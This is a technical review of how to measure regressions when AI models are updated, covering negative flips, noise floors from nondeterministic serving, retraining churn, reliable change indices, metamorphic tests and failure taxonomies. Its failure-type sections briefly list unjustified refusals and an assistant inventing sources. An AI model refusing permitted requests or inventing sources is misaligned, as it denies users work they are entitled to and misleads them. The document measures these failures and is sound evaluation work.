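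The evidence that flips predict worse answers is less clear for open conversation. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies on MT-Bench from 1 to 10. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.06 with 8-bit compression and to 7.02 with 4-bit compression. But Llama 2 13B's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under SmoothQuant, even though 8.7% of its MMLU answers flipped. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring. If the noise is that large, it could also account for some of the declines, especially as MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

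### Why the two directions nearly cancel

Compression corrects almost as many answers as it breaks, which seems odd. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that when a model answers wrongly, its top options are more often nearly tied, so compression changes those answers more easily.

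The *margin* is the gap in probability between the option a model chooses and the runner-up. Compression introduces small errors into the model's calculations, which shift these probabilities slightly. A slight shift can change the model's answer only if the margin is small. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. After 4-bit compression, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

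The published percentages are enough to work out what happens to 10,000 such questions:

- The original model gets about 6,320 right. Roughly 320 of those answers change, and all 320 become wrong.
- It gets about 3,680 wrong. Roughly 490 of those answers change. About half of the 490 land on the right option and the rest land on a different wrong one.
- The model therefore loses 320 right answers and gains about 245. Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, although 5.65% of answers have flipped.

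Half of the wrong answers that changed became right, well above the one in three expected by chance, presumably because the right option is often the model's second choice. Wrong answers also changed more often than right ones, and both effects were necessary for the gains to nearly cancel the losses. If wrong answers had changed only as often as right ones and had switched to other options at random, the model would have gained about 60 right answers instead of 245, and accuracy would have fallen by 2.6 points.

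The number of answers that become wrong after an update need not equal the number that become right. When Dutta and colleagues compressed Yi 34B to 4 bits, about 4.5% of its MMLU answers went from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. A more accurate model also has fewer wrong answers for a random disturbance to correct.

The 245 answers that changed from one wrong option to another don't count as flips. Including such changes would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%. They hardly matter on an exam, but in an assistant they can be changes in the type of failure.

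### Which answers a version update breaks

A new version of a model usually differs from the old one by much more than rounding. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the newer model is much stronger. The table gives the range across the other five.

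| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips as a share of the old version's right answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (competition maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
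| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, the share of right answers that became wrong depended little on how much the overall score improved. Gemma gained 14.2 points but still missed a quarter of the questions its old version had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 scored 0.6 points lower than its predecessor and missed 29% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. The GPQA figures probably overstate the loss of ability. These models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old version's right answers were lucky guesses that the new version would repeat only by chance.

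Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that could identify negative flips. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On multiple-choice questions, the best predictor was the new version's low confidence, meaning that it assigned a low probability to the option it chose. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro and 0.65 to 0.74 on GPQA. The old version's low confidence also worked fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84), as the margin explanation would suggest. The new version's confidence was usually enough for the simpler maths of GSM8K too.

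Comparing the two versions directly often helped on harder maths and on programming. One such comparison, likelihood drift, has both versions score the new version's answer token by token and measures how much more probable the answer is under the new version than under the old one. Adding it to confidence raised the AUROC on MATH by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates. It also helped for three of the five on HumanEval and four of the five on MBPP.

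Sheng and Lu suggest that the best signal depends on the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the probability of that decision carries most of the information. A program has hundreds of tokens, and one bad line can make it fail even if it looks probable throughout. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.42. Sheng and Lu's explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't account for why likelihood drift raised the AUROC on HumanEval by 0.215 for Gemma and lowered it by 0.112 for Mistral. Those two results are based on 17 and 10 negative flips, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

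These scores also depend on knowing which questions the old version got right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro falls to between 0.59 and 0.63, because low confidence also marks many questions that the old version got wrong.

This makes it hard to use the signals in a live system. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. For one Qwen update, ranking by confidence caught 40% of the negative flips on GSM8K. But the old version also fails on some requests that the new one handles correctly. In the three cases where they ranked requests by comparing the two versions, accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. They had chosen the signals after seeing the results.

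Developers can also train a new version to produce fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues cut the negative flip rate between two image classifiers from 6.4% to 2.4% by penalising departures from the old model's outputs, most heavily where the old model was right. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) train an adapter that makes a new language model more compatible with the old one.

### Commercial models and agents

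Small open models are convenient to study because researchers can inspect their probabilities. There is less evidence from commercial models, but it supports the same conclusion. In tests by Yu and colleagues with a simple grading prompt, the negative flip rate, or the share of all grades that went from right to wrong after an update, ranged from 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash to 28.0% for GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a negative flip rate of 5.7% even though it was more accurate than version 3.1.

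Yu and colleagues attribute these flips to the updates rather than to randomness, because each Gemini Flash model's accuracy barely changed across three runs. But individual answers can flip between runs even when accuracy is stable, so some of the 2.3% may be noise.

Flips are also common among agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares successive models on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. GPT-5 solved 66.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 solved 64.4%, but their results differed on 12.8%, so about 7.2% of tasks went from solved to unsolved and 5.6% went the other way. The software that ran the agent also changed between those two tests and may have caused some of the flips. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ran on the same agent software and had nearly equal scores, but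 their results differed on 12.0% of tasks.

The gains can be concentrated in one kind of work. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 bug-fixing tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108, but Opus failed on 37 of those 108. Half of the 62 tasks that only Opus solved came from SymPy, a mathematics library, while most of the tasks that both solved came from Django, a framework for building websites. Sonnet and Opus are different product lines, so moving from one to the other is a bigger change than a routine update.

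Changing only the software around a model has similar effects. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared the same agents with and without libraries of "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. Over 18 comparisons, the skills fixed 553 failures and broke 324 tasks that the agents had solved without them. On 392 spreadsheet tasks, one library fixed 30 failures and broke 27 tasks for an agent running GPT-5.4-mini, raising its pass rate from 65.8% to 66.6%.

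Counting only what an update fixes can lead to the wrong choice. On 94 questions about financial documents, the library that fixed the most failures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 12 but broke 7 answers that had been correct. Another library fixed 10 and broke 2, so it did better overall.

Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so they can't tell how many of these changes would have occurred without skills. They also compared three libraries with the same baseline run, so one lucky success in that run could be counted as three broken tasks.

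*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran every task eight times, which makes its results more reliable. It used four automated methods to rewrite the prompts, tools and code around GPT-5.4 while leaving the model itself unchanged. Applying each method to two agent programs and two sets of tasks produced 16 updated agents. Each updated agent solved some tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, but also failed all eight attempts at between two and ten tasks that the original had solved at least once.

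The agent that lost ten tasks still improved overall. On 97 customer service tasks for a bank, its average success rate rose from 27.4% to 32.6%, and the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from 53 to 56, with 13 gained and ten lost. Some of the ten losses may be bad luck, since an agent that succeeds at a task one time in eight has a 34% chance of failing eight times in a row. Other losses are harder to attribute to chance. The original version of another agent completed a request in five of eight attempts, but the updated version never completed it. In the failed attempt that Wang and colleagues examined, the updated agent opened the customer's current account but not the savings account the customer had also requested.

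### Inputs, answer keys and severity

A flip rate applies to the inputs that produced it and may differ greatly on others. After the same Mistral update, the new version failed 14% of the MBPP problems that the old version had answered correctly, and 55% of those on MATH. The rate also depends on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues had the models grade passages against a list of specific questions, the negative flip rate for the update to GPT-5 mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%. An operator should therefore test with inputs and prompts that resemble those in the system's real use.

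A paired comparison requires a grader that can tell right from wrong, however, and real requests rarely come with correct answers to check against. The grader's mistakes can also look like flips. The spreadsheet test that Tank and Nama used marks a task as failed if the grading software can't recalculate a formula, even when the formula is correct. An agent that switches from typing in values to writing formulas can therefore appear to fail tasks it still does correctly.

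Essays or advice may have no right answer. A developer can set a pass mark on a quality score, but then a tiny change that crosses the mark counts as a flip, while a large decline that stays above it doesn't.

A flip count also doesn't measure severity. In one case in Yu and colleagues' data, failures became less frequent but larger. With the list of questions as the prompt, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash raised the share of exactly right grades on one test set from 52.9% to 54.1%. But the average error, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.627 to 0.638. Among the wrong grades alone, the average distance from the human grade grew from 1.33 points to 1.39.

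## Separating real change from random variation

Most of the flip counts so far come from studies that ran each version once, so they mix the effects of an update with changes that would have appeared without one. Those changes come mainly from random sampling of answers, the hardware and software that serve the model, and, if developers retrained it, randomness in training.

### Why the same model gives different answers

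A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the system always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that an answer can therefore depend on how busy the server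 is. The company asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

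Variation of this kind can also change a verdict. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini models on 70 prompts that asked whether a device's documents met a requirement. Each deployment received identical requests five times a day on two consecutive days. Within a day, the verdict changed on as many as 18 of the 70 prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs each day, but on one or two prompts the verdict differed between the two days, which a single-day test would have missed.

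Most of these deployments reject or ignore a temperature setting of 0, so part of the variation comes from ordinary sampling. To isolate the server's effect, Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, with eight clients sending requests at once. The verdict changed on 5 of the 70 prompts, and the full text changed on 58. Neither changed on any prompt when the server used batch-independent arithmetic, but the run took 18% longer.

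The amount of variation also depends on which part of the output is compared. When Claude Opus 5.5 ran through Anthropic's own interface, its verdict changed on 11 of the 70 prompts, the passages it cited changed on 23, and its wording changed on all 70. An operator watching for invented sources therefore needs a noise floor for citations as well as for right and wrong answers.

### Measuring the noise floor

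Running the same version of a system twice on the same inputs and counting the results that differ gives the noise floor, the amount of change to expect without an update. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B on 200 maths problems. In the second run, the model got 9 problems wrong that it had previously got right, and 6 right that it had previously got wrong. If an update had come between the runs, the model would have seemed to forget more than it learned. In a similar test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4, so batching caused most of the noise but not all of it.

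In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured several sources of change separately. They used two models that pick one option from a fixed list, such as a list of possible intents behind a customer's message, and two common programs for serving models, vLLM and llama.cpp. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed, including changes from one wrong option to another.

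| Comparison | Smaller model (9 billion parameters) | Larger model (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original before and after a llama.cpp restart | 0 | 0 |
| Original before and after a vLLM restart | 0 | 4 |
| 8-bit copy before and after a vLLM restart | 5 | 0 |
| 4-bit copy before and after a vLLM restart | 20 | 22 |
| Original in two different serving programs | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Original against 8-bit copy, both in vLLM | 51 | 39 |
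| Original against 4-bit copy, both in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The effect of an update is the number of decisions it changes beyond the floor, which is the number that change after a restart alone. For the smaller model, 8-bit compression changed 51 decisions and restarting the 8-bit copy changed 5, so the excess is 46, or 1.9% of all decisions (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 2.5%).

It is better still to measure a floor for both versions and subtract the average. Suppose the old version answers a question correctly with probability *p* and the new version with probability *q*. Single runs of the two versions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those two floors gives

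[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If the runs are independent, the excess for each question is the square of the change in its chance of a right answer. The excess is therefore zero when that chance hasn't changed, however erratic the answers are, but it understates moderate shifts. If the chance falls from 90% to 50%, single runs disagree 50% of the time, the floor is 34%, and the excess is 16%. A hundred such questions add only 16 flips to the excess, though all of them got worse.

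Some systems show no measurable random variation. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) reran a small decision model with different batch sizes and input orders, and none of 2,294 decisions changed. Storing the model's numbers in a 16-bit format then changed 0.2% of decisions on data like its training data and 2.2% on public test questions. Because the reruns had changed no decisions, Khan and Tiwari could attribute all of these changes to the new format.

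A noise floor estimated from a single comparison can be badly wrong. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger model's 4-bit copy a third time, it differed from the second start on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. Xu and colleagues found similar variation in a rarer event, in which the model fails a problem in all of 128 attempts and then solves it at least twice in another 128. One comparison of the untrained model with itself found no such case among 25 problems, but the average rate over 110 comparisons was 5.8%. With four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. With nine, it stayed within two percentage points of the value from all eleven.

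Two runs aren't enough to distinguish steady randomness from a temporary fault. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) changed between two runs, but a temporary fault in the service relaying the requests could have caused the same changes.

Harmless differences in wording can change results too. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on 150 tasks that involve calling software functions correctly. Over ten runs at temperature 0, only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks ever changed result. They then made neutral edits to the requests, such as adding labels around them, and report 11 to 58 times as much variation as between reruns. That ratio is misleading, because it compares the spread of results on individual tasks with the spread of the total score. Their figures can be converted into flips:

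| Model | Flips between two reruns | Flips between two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1.3% | 3.5% |

Wording mattered a lot for one model, somewhat for another, and hardly at all for a third. When an update only edits a prompt, neutral rewordings are probably a better baseline than reruns.

### Retraining reassigns errors

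An answer that changes on one rerun can change back on the next, but a retrained model keeps its new tendencies as long as it stays in service.

For many tasks, a large number of models have nearly the same accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an update replaces one such model with another. On yes-or-no decisions, a model that is 90% accurate and one that is 91% accurate may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap. A lender's choice between two such models barely affects its overall accuracy, but it does affect which applicants the lender wrongly refuses.

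Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained small neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data. A network trained on the full data and one trained on a random half gave different predictions in 4.2% to 5.8% of cases. When the second network was trained on 95% of the data instead, predictions differed in 0.7% to 2.9% of cases. Even the lowest rate, 0.7% for mortgages, means different predictions for 700 of every 100,000 applicants.

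Many of these changes are predictable. The researchers trained several near-equivalent copies of the old model and marked every case on which any two copies disagreed. For standard networks, the marked cases included 73% to 85% of the predictions that changed after the smaller data update, but a smaller share after the larger one. Before releasing an update, an operator can therefore find many of the people whose results depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

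Churn can be much higher when more of the training data changes. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained ten copies of a classifier on each of nine chemistry datasets. They trained each copy on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the same training set. Two copies differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but they classified 8.0% to 21.8% of molecules differently. Routine updates probably cause less churn, because two bootstrap samples share only about 40% of the original examples and these training sets were small (304 to 4,658 molecules). Averaging five models trained on different bootstrap samples cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Averaging five models trained on the same sample with different random seeds didn't reliably reduce churn.

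The results of training a language model also depend partly on chance. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times on its own most common answers, changing only the random seed. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points with one seed and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the other two. A developer who trained the model only once could have concluded either that the method works or that it does harm.

When an update involves retraining, the baseline for random variation is the difference between the old version and a retrained copy of it. Comparing the update's churn with this baseline shows how much of it the developer's deliberate changes caused. The rest can still do harm, because it also changes the results people get.

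### The reliable change index

Finding out which inputs changed requires running each of them several times. Cacioli borrowed a method from clinical psychology, the *reliable change index*, which therapists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. This index lies behind the Llama and Qwen comparisons described earlier, in which each version answered 2,000 questions ten times. For each question,

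reliable change index = (new score − old score) ÷ √(old error² + new error²)

A score is the share of the ten answers that were right. The errors are standard errors, which Cacioli estimated from how well the two halves of each version's answers agreed. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

For Llama, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so the divisor is 0.085. If the old version got a question right seven times out of ten and the new one five, the index is (0.5 − 0.7) ÷ 0.085 = −2.4, which is a reliable decline. A fall from seven to six gives −1.2, which is not. Llama reliably improved on 11.0% of all 2,000 questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. Qwen reliably improved on 15.3% and reliably worsened on 12.7%.

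"Reliable" is too strong a word for some of these changes. The index applies the same average error to every question, and that error is small because most questions were almost always answered correctly or almost always answered incorrectly. If a question had a 60% chance of a right answer under both versions, its number of right answers would still differ by two or more about half the time, and the index would count each of those differences as reliable. Cacioli reports that even more changes counted as reliable when the error varied with difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic for questions of middling difficulty. But many changes were far too large to be noise. Among the Qwen questions that changed, the median shift was nine answers out of ten.

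The paper also gives Llama's churn as 62.1% in the text but 44.7% in a table, both among the 952 questions left after excluding those with no detectable change. The 11.0% and 10.3% above match the lower figure. The paper states that a single run at temperature 0 "falsely flags 25% of unchanged items", but 25% is the share of flagged questions that had not reliably changed (83 of 329). Single runs flagged only about 5% of the roughly 1,572 questions that had not reliably changed, and they missed 42% of the reliable changes.

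To check the counts against chance, Cacioli shuffled the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times. For Qwen, 306 questions improved, just above the limit of 299 that chance would rarely exceed, but only 254 worsened. This check appears to test only the direction of change. Swapping the labels turns a decline into an improvement and leaves the total at 560, so chance alone gives about 280 of each. The result therefore shows that declines weren't in the majority, but it doesn't establish whether the 254 declines were noise. For Llama, the paper compares counts from the larger set of changes (321 and 270) with a limit of 229 that fits the smaller set. The smaller set's own counts, about 220 and 206, both fall below that limit. Comparing half of a version's answers with its other half would better test whether the amount of change exceeds noise.

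The reversals described earlier, in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen, are more convincing. Noise affects both versions alike, so it should produce about as many improvements as declines within each subject. The subjects differed by more than chance would explain.

### Regression to the mean

The Llama results also seem to show that the update hurt performance on the questions the old version answered most accurately. Of the 187 questions that the old version got right at least eight times in ten, accuracy reliably fell on 105 and rose on none. Of the 454 that it got right at most twice in ten, accuracy rose on 163 and fell on none.

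Much of this pattern would appear without any update. Some of the questions with the highest scores scored high partly by luck, so on average the group will score lower next time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and answers each one ten times. It will get about 107 of them right all ten times. If it answers those 107 ten more times each, it will average eight out of ten, and on about 67 of them it will score eight or lower. With the error estimated for Llama, the reliable change index would count those 67 as declines, even though the model hadn't changed.

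Two other things exaggerate the pattern. A perfect score can fall but not rise. Cacioli also excluded questions that both versions always got right, so a question with a perfect old score stayed in the analysis only if the new version missed it at least once. The paper uses regression to the mean to explain why scores fell on easy questions and rose on hard ones.

To avoid mistaking regression to the mean for a real change, a developer can sort questions into easy and hard using one set of the old version's runs, then compare the new version with a separate set of runs from the old version. Good luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so if the easy questions still score lower under the new version, the decline isn't due to regression to the mean.

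Regression to the mean can make an update look better than it is. If a team releases a fix after an unusually bad week, the number of failures will probably fall the following week whether or not the fix works.

### What to run, and how many times

A reasonable starting point is to run each version five times on the same inputs, with the same settings, grader and serving software. Changing the software at the same time makes the update's effect hard to isolate. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's data, compressing the smaller model to 8 bits changed 51 decisions, but compressing it and switching the serving software together changed only 47, because some of the changes cancelled out. It also helps to alternate the two versions, restart the servers between runs where possible, and spread the runs over at least two days.

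Five runs of each version give ten comparisons of each version with itself and 25 comparisons between versions. The excess is the average difference between versions minus the average difference within them. The operator can calculate the excess separately for each failure type and group of people. The spread of the self-comparisons gives a rough idea of how far to trust it.

There is no firm basis for choosing exactly five runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland name five or more restarts as the next step for their work, while Xu and colleagues found that four evaluations were too few for a rare event and nine were enough. Nine or ten runs are safer if the excess is close to the floor or the failure type is rare. Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question. That may be enough to tell easy questions from hard ones, but it is far too few to tell whether performance on a particular question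 got worse.

That decision takes many more runs. The usual sample-size formula gives about 17 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 50% on one question, and about 36 for a fall from 80% to 50%. Doing this for every input would be wasteful, so a developer can use the first five runs to pick out suspicious inputs, then rerun only those and judge them on the new runs alone, with a correction for testing many inputs.

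If the update involved retraining, the developer should also retrain the old version with at least three seeds, the minimum Xu and colleagues recommend. Customers of a commercial model can't do this, so they can measure how much an update changed their results but not how much retraining the old version would have changed them.

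## Regression test suites and the sorting of failures into types

A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that programmers rerun after each change. The cases usually cover failures that would matter, including bugs found in earlier versions. A conventional program should give the same output for the same input, so if a test that used to pass now fails, the change has probably broken something, and the team blocks the release until someone fixes it. The suite therefore combines a paired comparison of the old and new versions with a rule for deciding whether to release.

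Regression tests for an AI system need to be rerun even when the system's own code stays the same. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) points out that the trigger can be a supplier's new model or an edit to the documents that an assistant searches.

### Pass rates and limits

When a model's outputs vary between runs, a rule that any failed test blocks the release would block almost every release. Suppose a suite has 200 cases and the model passes each of them 95% of the time. About ten cases will fail in each run, mostly different ones each time, even if the model hasn't changed. A developer can instead run each case several times, measure pass rates, and set a separate limit for each failure type.

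*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant. Its database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, its JSON (a strict format that other programs read) must always be valid, and its code must never fail a security check.

A small suite can't verify that a model meets a limit of 100%. If all 40 outputs are valid, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 outputs without a failure. Such limits also block good versions, since a model that gets the format right 99% of the time has a one in three chance of failing at least once in 40 outputs. Chishti and colleagues list the choice of limits and the number of repeats among the problems they haven't solved.

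The approach was tested on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, using 25 prompts, each run by hand three to five times. Results for login and database code were mostly stable across models, but results for tasks that required structured output were not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data the prompt hadn't asked for, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a set of items.

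This trial shows that format failures can change while other skills hold steady, but it's too small to show how often that happens. The paper gives no pass rates, and some of its comparisons are between product lines rather than successive versions. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by Anthropic, but with so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as likely.

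### Testing without a right answer

A *metamorphic test* checks whether two answers are consistent with each other, so it works even when nobody knows the right answer to either question. Suppose a chatbot tells people whether they qualify for a housing benefit that stops above a certain income. A tester asks about a household that earns £30,000, then about the same household with £35,000. If the chatbot says that the household earns too much at £30,000, it must say the same at £35,000. If it says instead that the household qualifies at £35,000, at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

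Software can generate thousands of such pairs. If the old version contradicts itself on 20 pairs in 1,000 and the new version on 60, the update has tripled this type of failure. But two wrong answers can be consistent, and a chatbot that turned everyone away would pass every test. Metamorphic tests therefore can't replace cases with known answers.

The most common metamorphic relations require the answer to stay the same when the wording changes. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports about 550,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations. The models violated the relations 18% of the time on average, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

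Many violations are false alarms, because a small edit can change what a sentence means. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a manual check of 937 violations, of which only about 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026) puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task. False alarms distort a comparison of two versions less, since both are tested on the same badly formed pairs. It's still worth reading a sample of violations before letting a relation block a release.

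*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that applies metamorphic tests to updates of text classifiers. The tool creates pairs of original and edited inputs once, stores them, and runs every new version on them. For each metamorphic relation, a rule for how an edit should affect the output, it compares the two versions only on inputs whose original wording both classify correctly. This excludes ordinary negative flips, where the new version misclassifies an original input that the old one got right, so the comparison measures only the effect of the edit. The team releasing the classifier decides in advance which relations can block a release and which only produce a warning.

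In their trial, Hossain and colleagues updated a BERT-type classifier three times. They retrained it, then distilled it (trained a smaller model to imitate it), then quantised the smaller model to 8 bits. Across 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 came from the general robustness tests, which add spaces, change capital letters or introduce typing errors. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantisation caused only one.

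In one case, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Retraining raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%. But on 7,513 examples that both versions got right, adding spaces changed the old version's answer about 2,320 times and the new version's about 4,160 times.

The retrained classifier may have lost less robustness than these figures suggest. Guessing among three labels gives 33% accuracy, so the original classifier was weak, and a weak classifier that gives most inputs the same label will pass many tests of this kind. Hossain and colleagues also compared only one retrained copy, so they can't separate the effect of their changes from the variation that retraining causes on its own. Their results, from four small classifiers, are limited evidence about today's assistants.

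### Where failure types come from

A regression suite can set limits only for failure types that someone has named. Zhou gives a fixed list of six risks for software in regulated fields: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Keeping the same headings makes versions comparable, but a new kind of failure will end up under the nearest heading or under "other". *ProbeLLM* (2026) similarly argues that tests with fixed failure criteria can miss new weaknesses because models' errors shift as the models develop.

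The alternative is open review, in which someone reads the failures without a list of types and names the patterns they find. This can reveal new types, but two reviewers will divide the same failures differently, and one reviewer may divide them differently from one month to the next. If "misleading summary" appears only in the second review, the system may have changed or the reviewer may have started using a new label.

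*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) automates both approaches. A language model compares each wrong answer with a reference answer or other models' correct answers, where these exist, then finds the first major error and gives it a short label. It then merges the labels into categories. Applying this method to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets produced a fixed list of 17 types, including factual errors, unjustified refusals and missing required elements. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recommend creating new categories to study one system in depth and using the fixed list for comparisons over time.

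Reading the answers matters because a question's topic is a poor guide to why a model failed. On three tests meant to measure knowledge and reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out something the question asked for.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the 17 types cover 95.2% of failures, but they measured this on the same failures they had used to create the list, so it doesn't show how well the list would fit a later model. They also report 92% accuracy in assigning types, but in that test a second model only had to choose between the assigned type and another drawn at random. The difficulty of that choice depends on which type is drawn, since "incomplete reasoning" is much easier to tell from "unit conversion error" than from "missing required element".

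Counting only the first error in each answer can also create an apparent shift. Suppose an assistant misreads a question and then invents a source. The grader records only the misreading. If an update fixes the misreading but not the invention, the grader now records an invented source for the same request, although the assistant also invented one before the update. Recording every error in an answer avoids this problem.

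A developer can get the benefits of both a fixed list of failure types and open-ended review by mixing failures from the two versions, hiding which version produced each, and having reviewers describe them without the list. The reviewers add any new types to the list, and the grader then sorts both versions' failures again. A rise in the share of failures sorted as "other" is an easily measured sign that another open-ended review is due.

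### Searching for groups and differences nobody has named

An update can also concentrate failures on inputs that nobody thought to track, such as long questions or questions in Portuguese. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) explain in *CASPER* that single test cases are too fine to show this and the total is too coarse. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term *slice discovery* for the search for coherent groups of inputs that a model tends to get wrong.

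If the inputs have recorded features, such as length or language, a decision tree can find groups of inputs where failures are concentrated. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tool that repeatedly splits the data by the features that best separate failures from successes. It shows each resulting group's error rate and share of all errors. To find out what an update broke, an analyst can have the tree separate negative flips, rather than all failures, from other inputs.

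Photographs and free text rarely have such features. Eyuboglu and colleagues used software to group inputs with similar content, then had people check whether each group matched its proposed name. This is how they found the drop mentioned earlier, in which Google's image service became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at recognising people in black-and-white photographs between 2020 and 2022.

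Muse and colleagues grouped programming tasks by how an agent went about them, for example how much it moved between exploring, editing and testing code. Replacing Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Opus raised the share of tasks solved from 71.4% to 76.8%, but performance got worse on 7 of the 52 groups.

Chance could account for some or all of those seven groups. The groups had only 5 to 16 tasks, and one extra failure was enough to count a group as worse. The method also groups tasks that the old version nearly always solved or nearly always failed, so regression to the mean alone would make some of the best groups look worse. If an agent has a 95% chance of solving each of eight tasks, it will fail at least one of them in a third of all runs. The seven groups are worth rerunning, but these results don't yet show that the update did harm.

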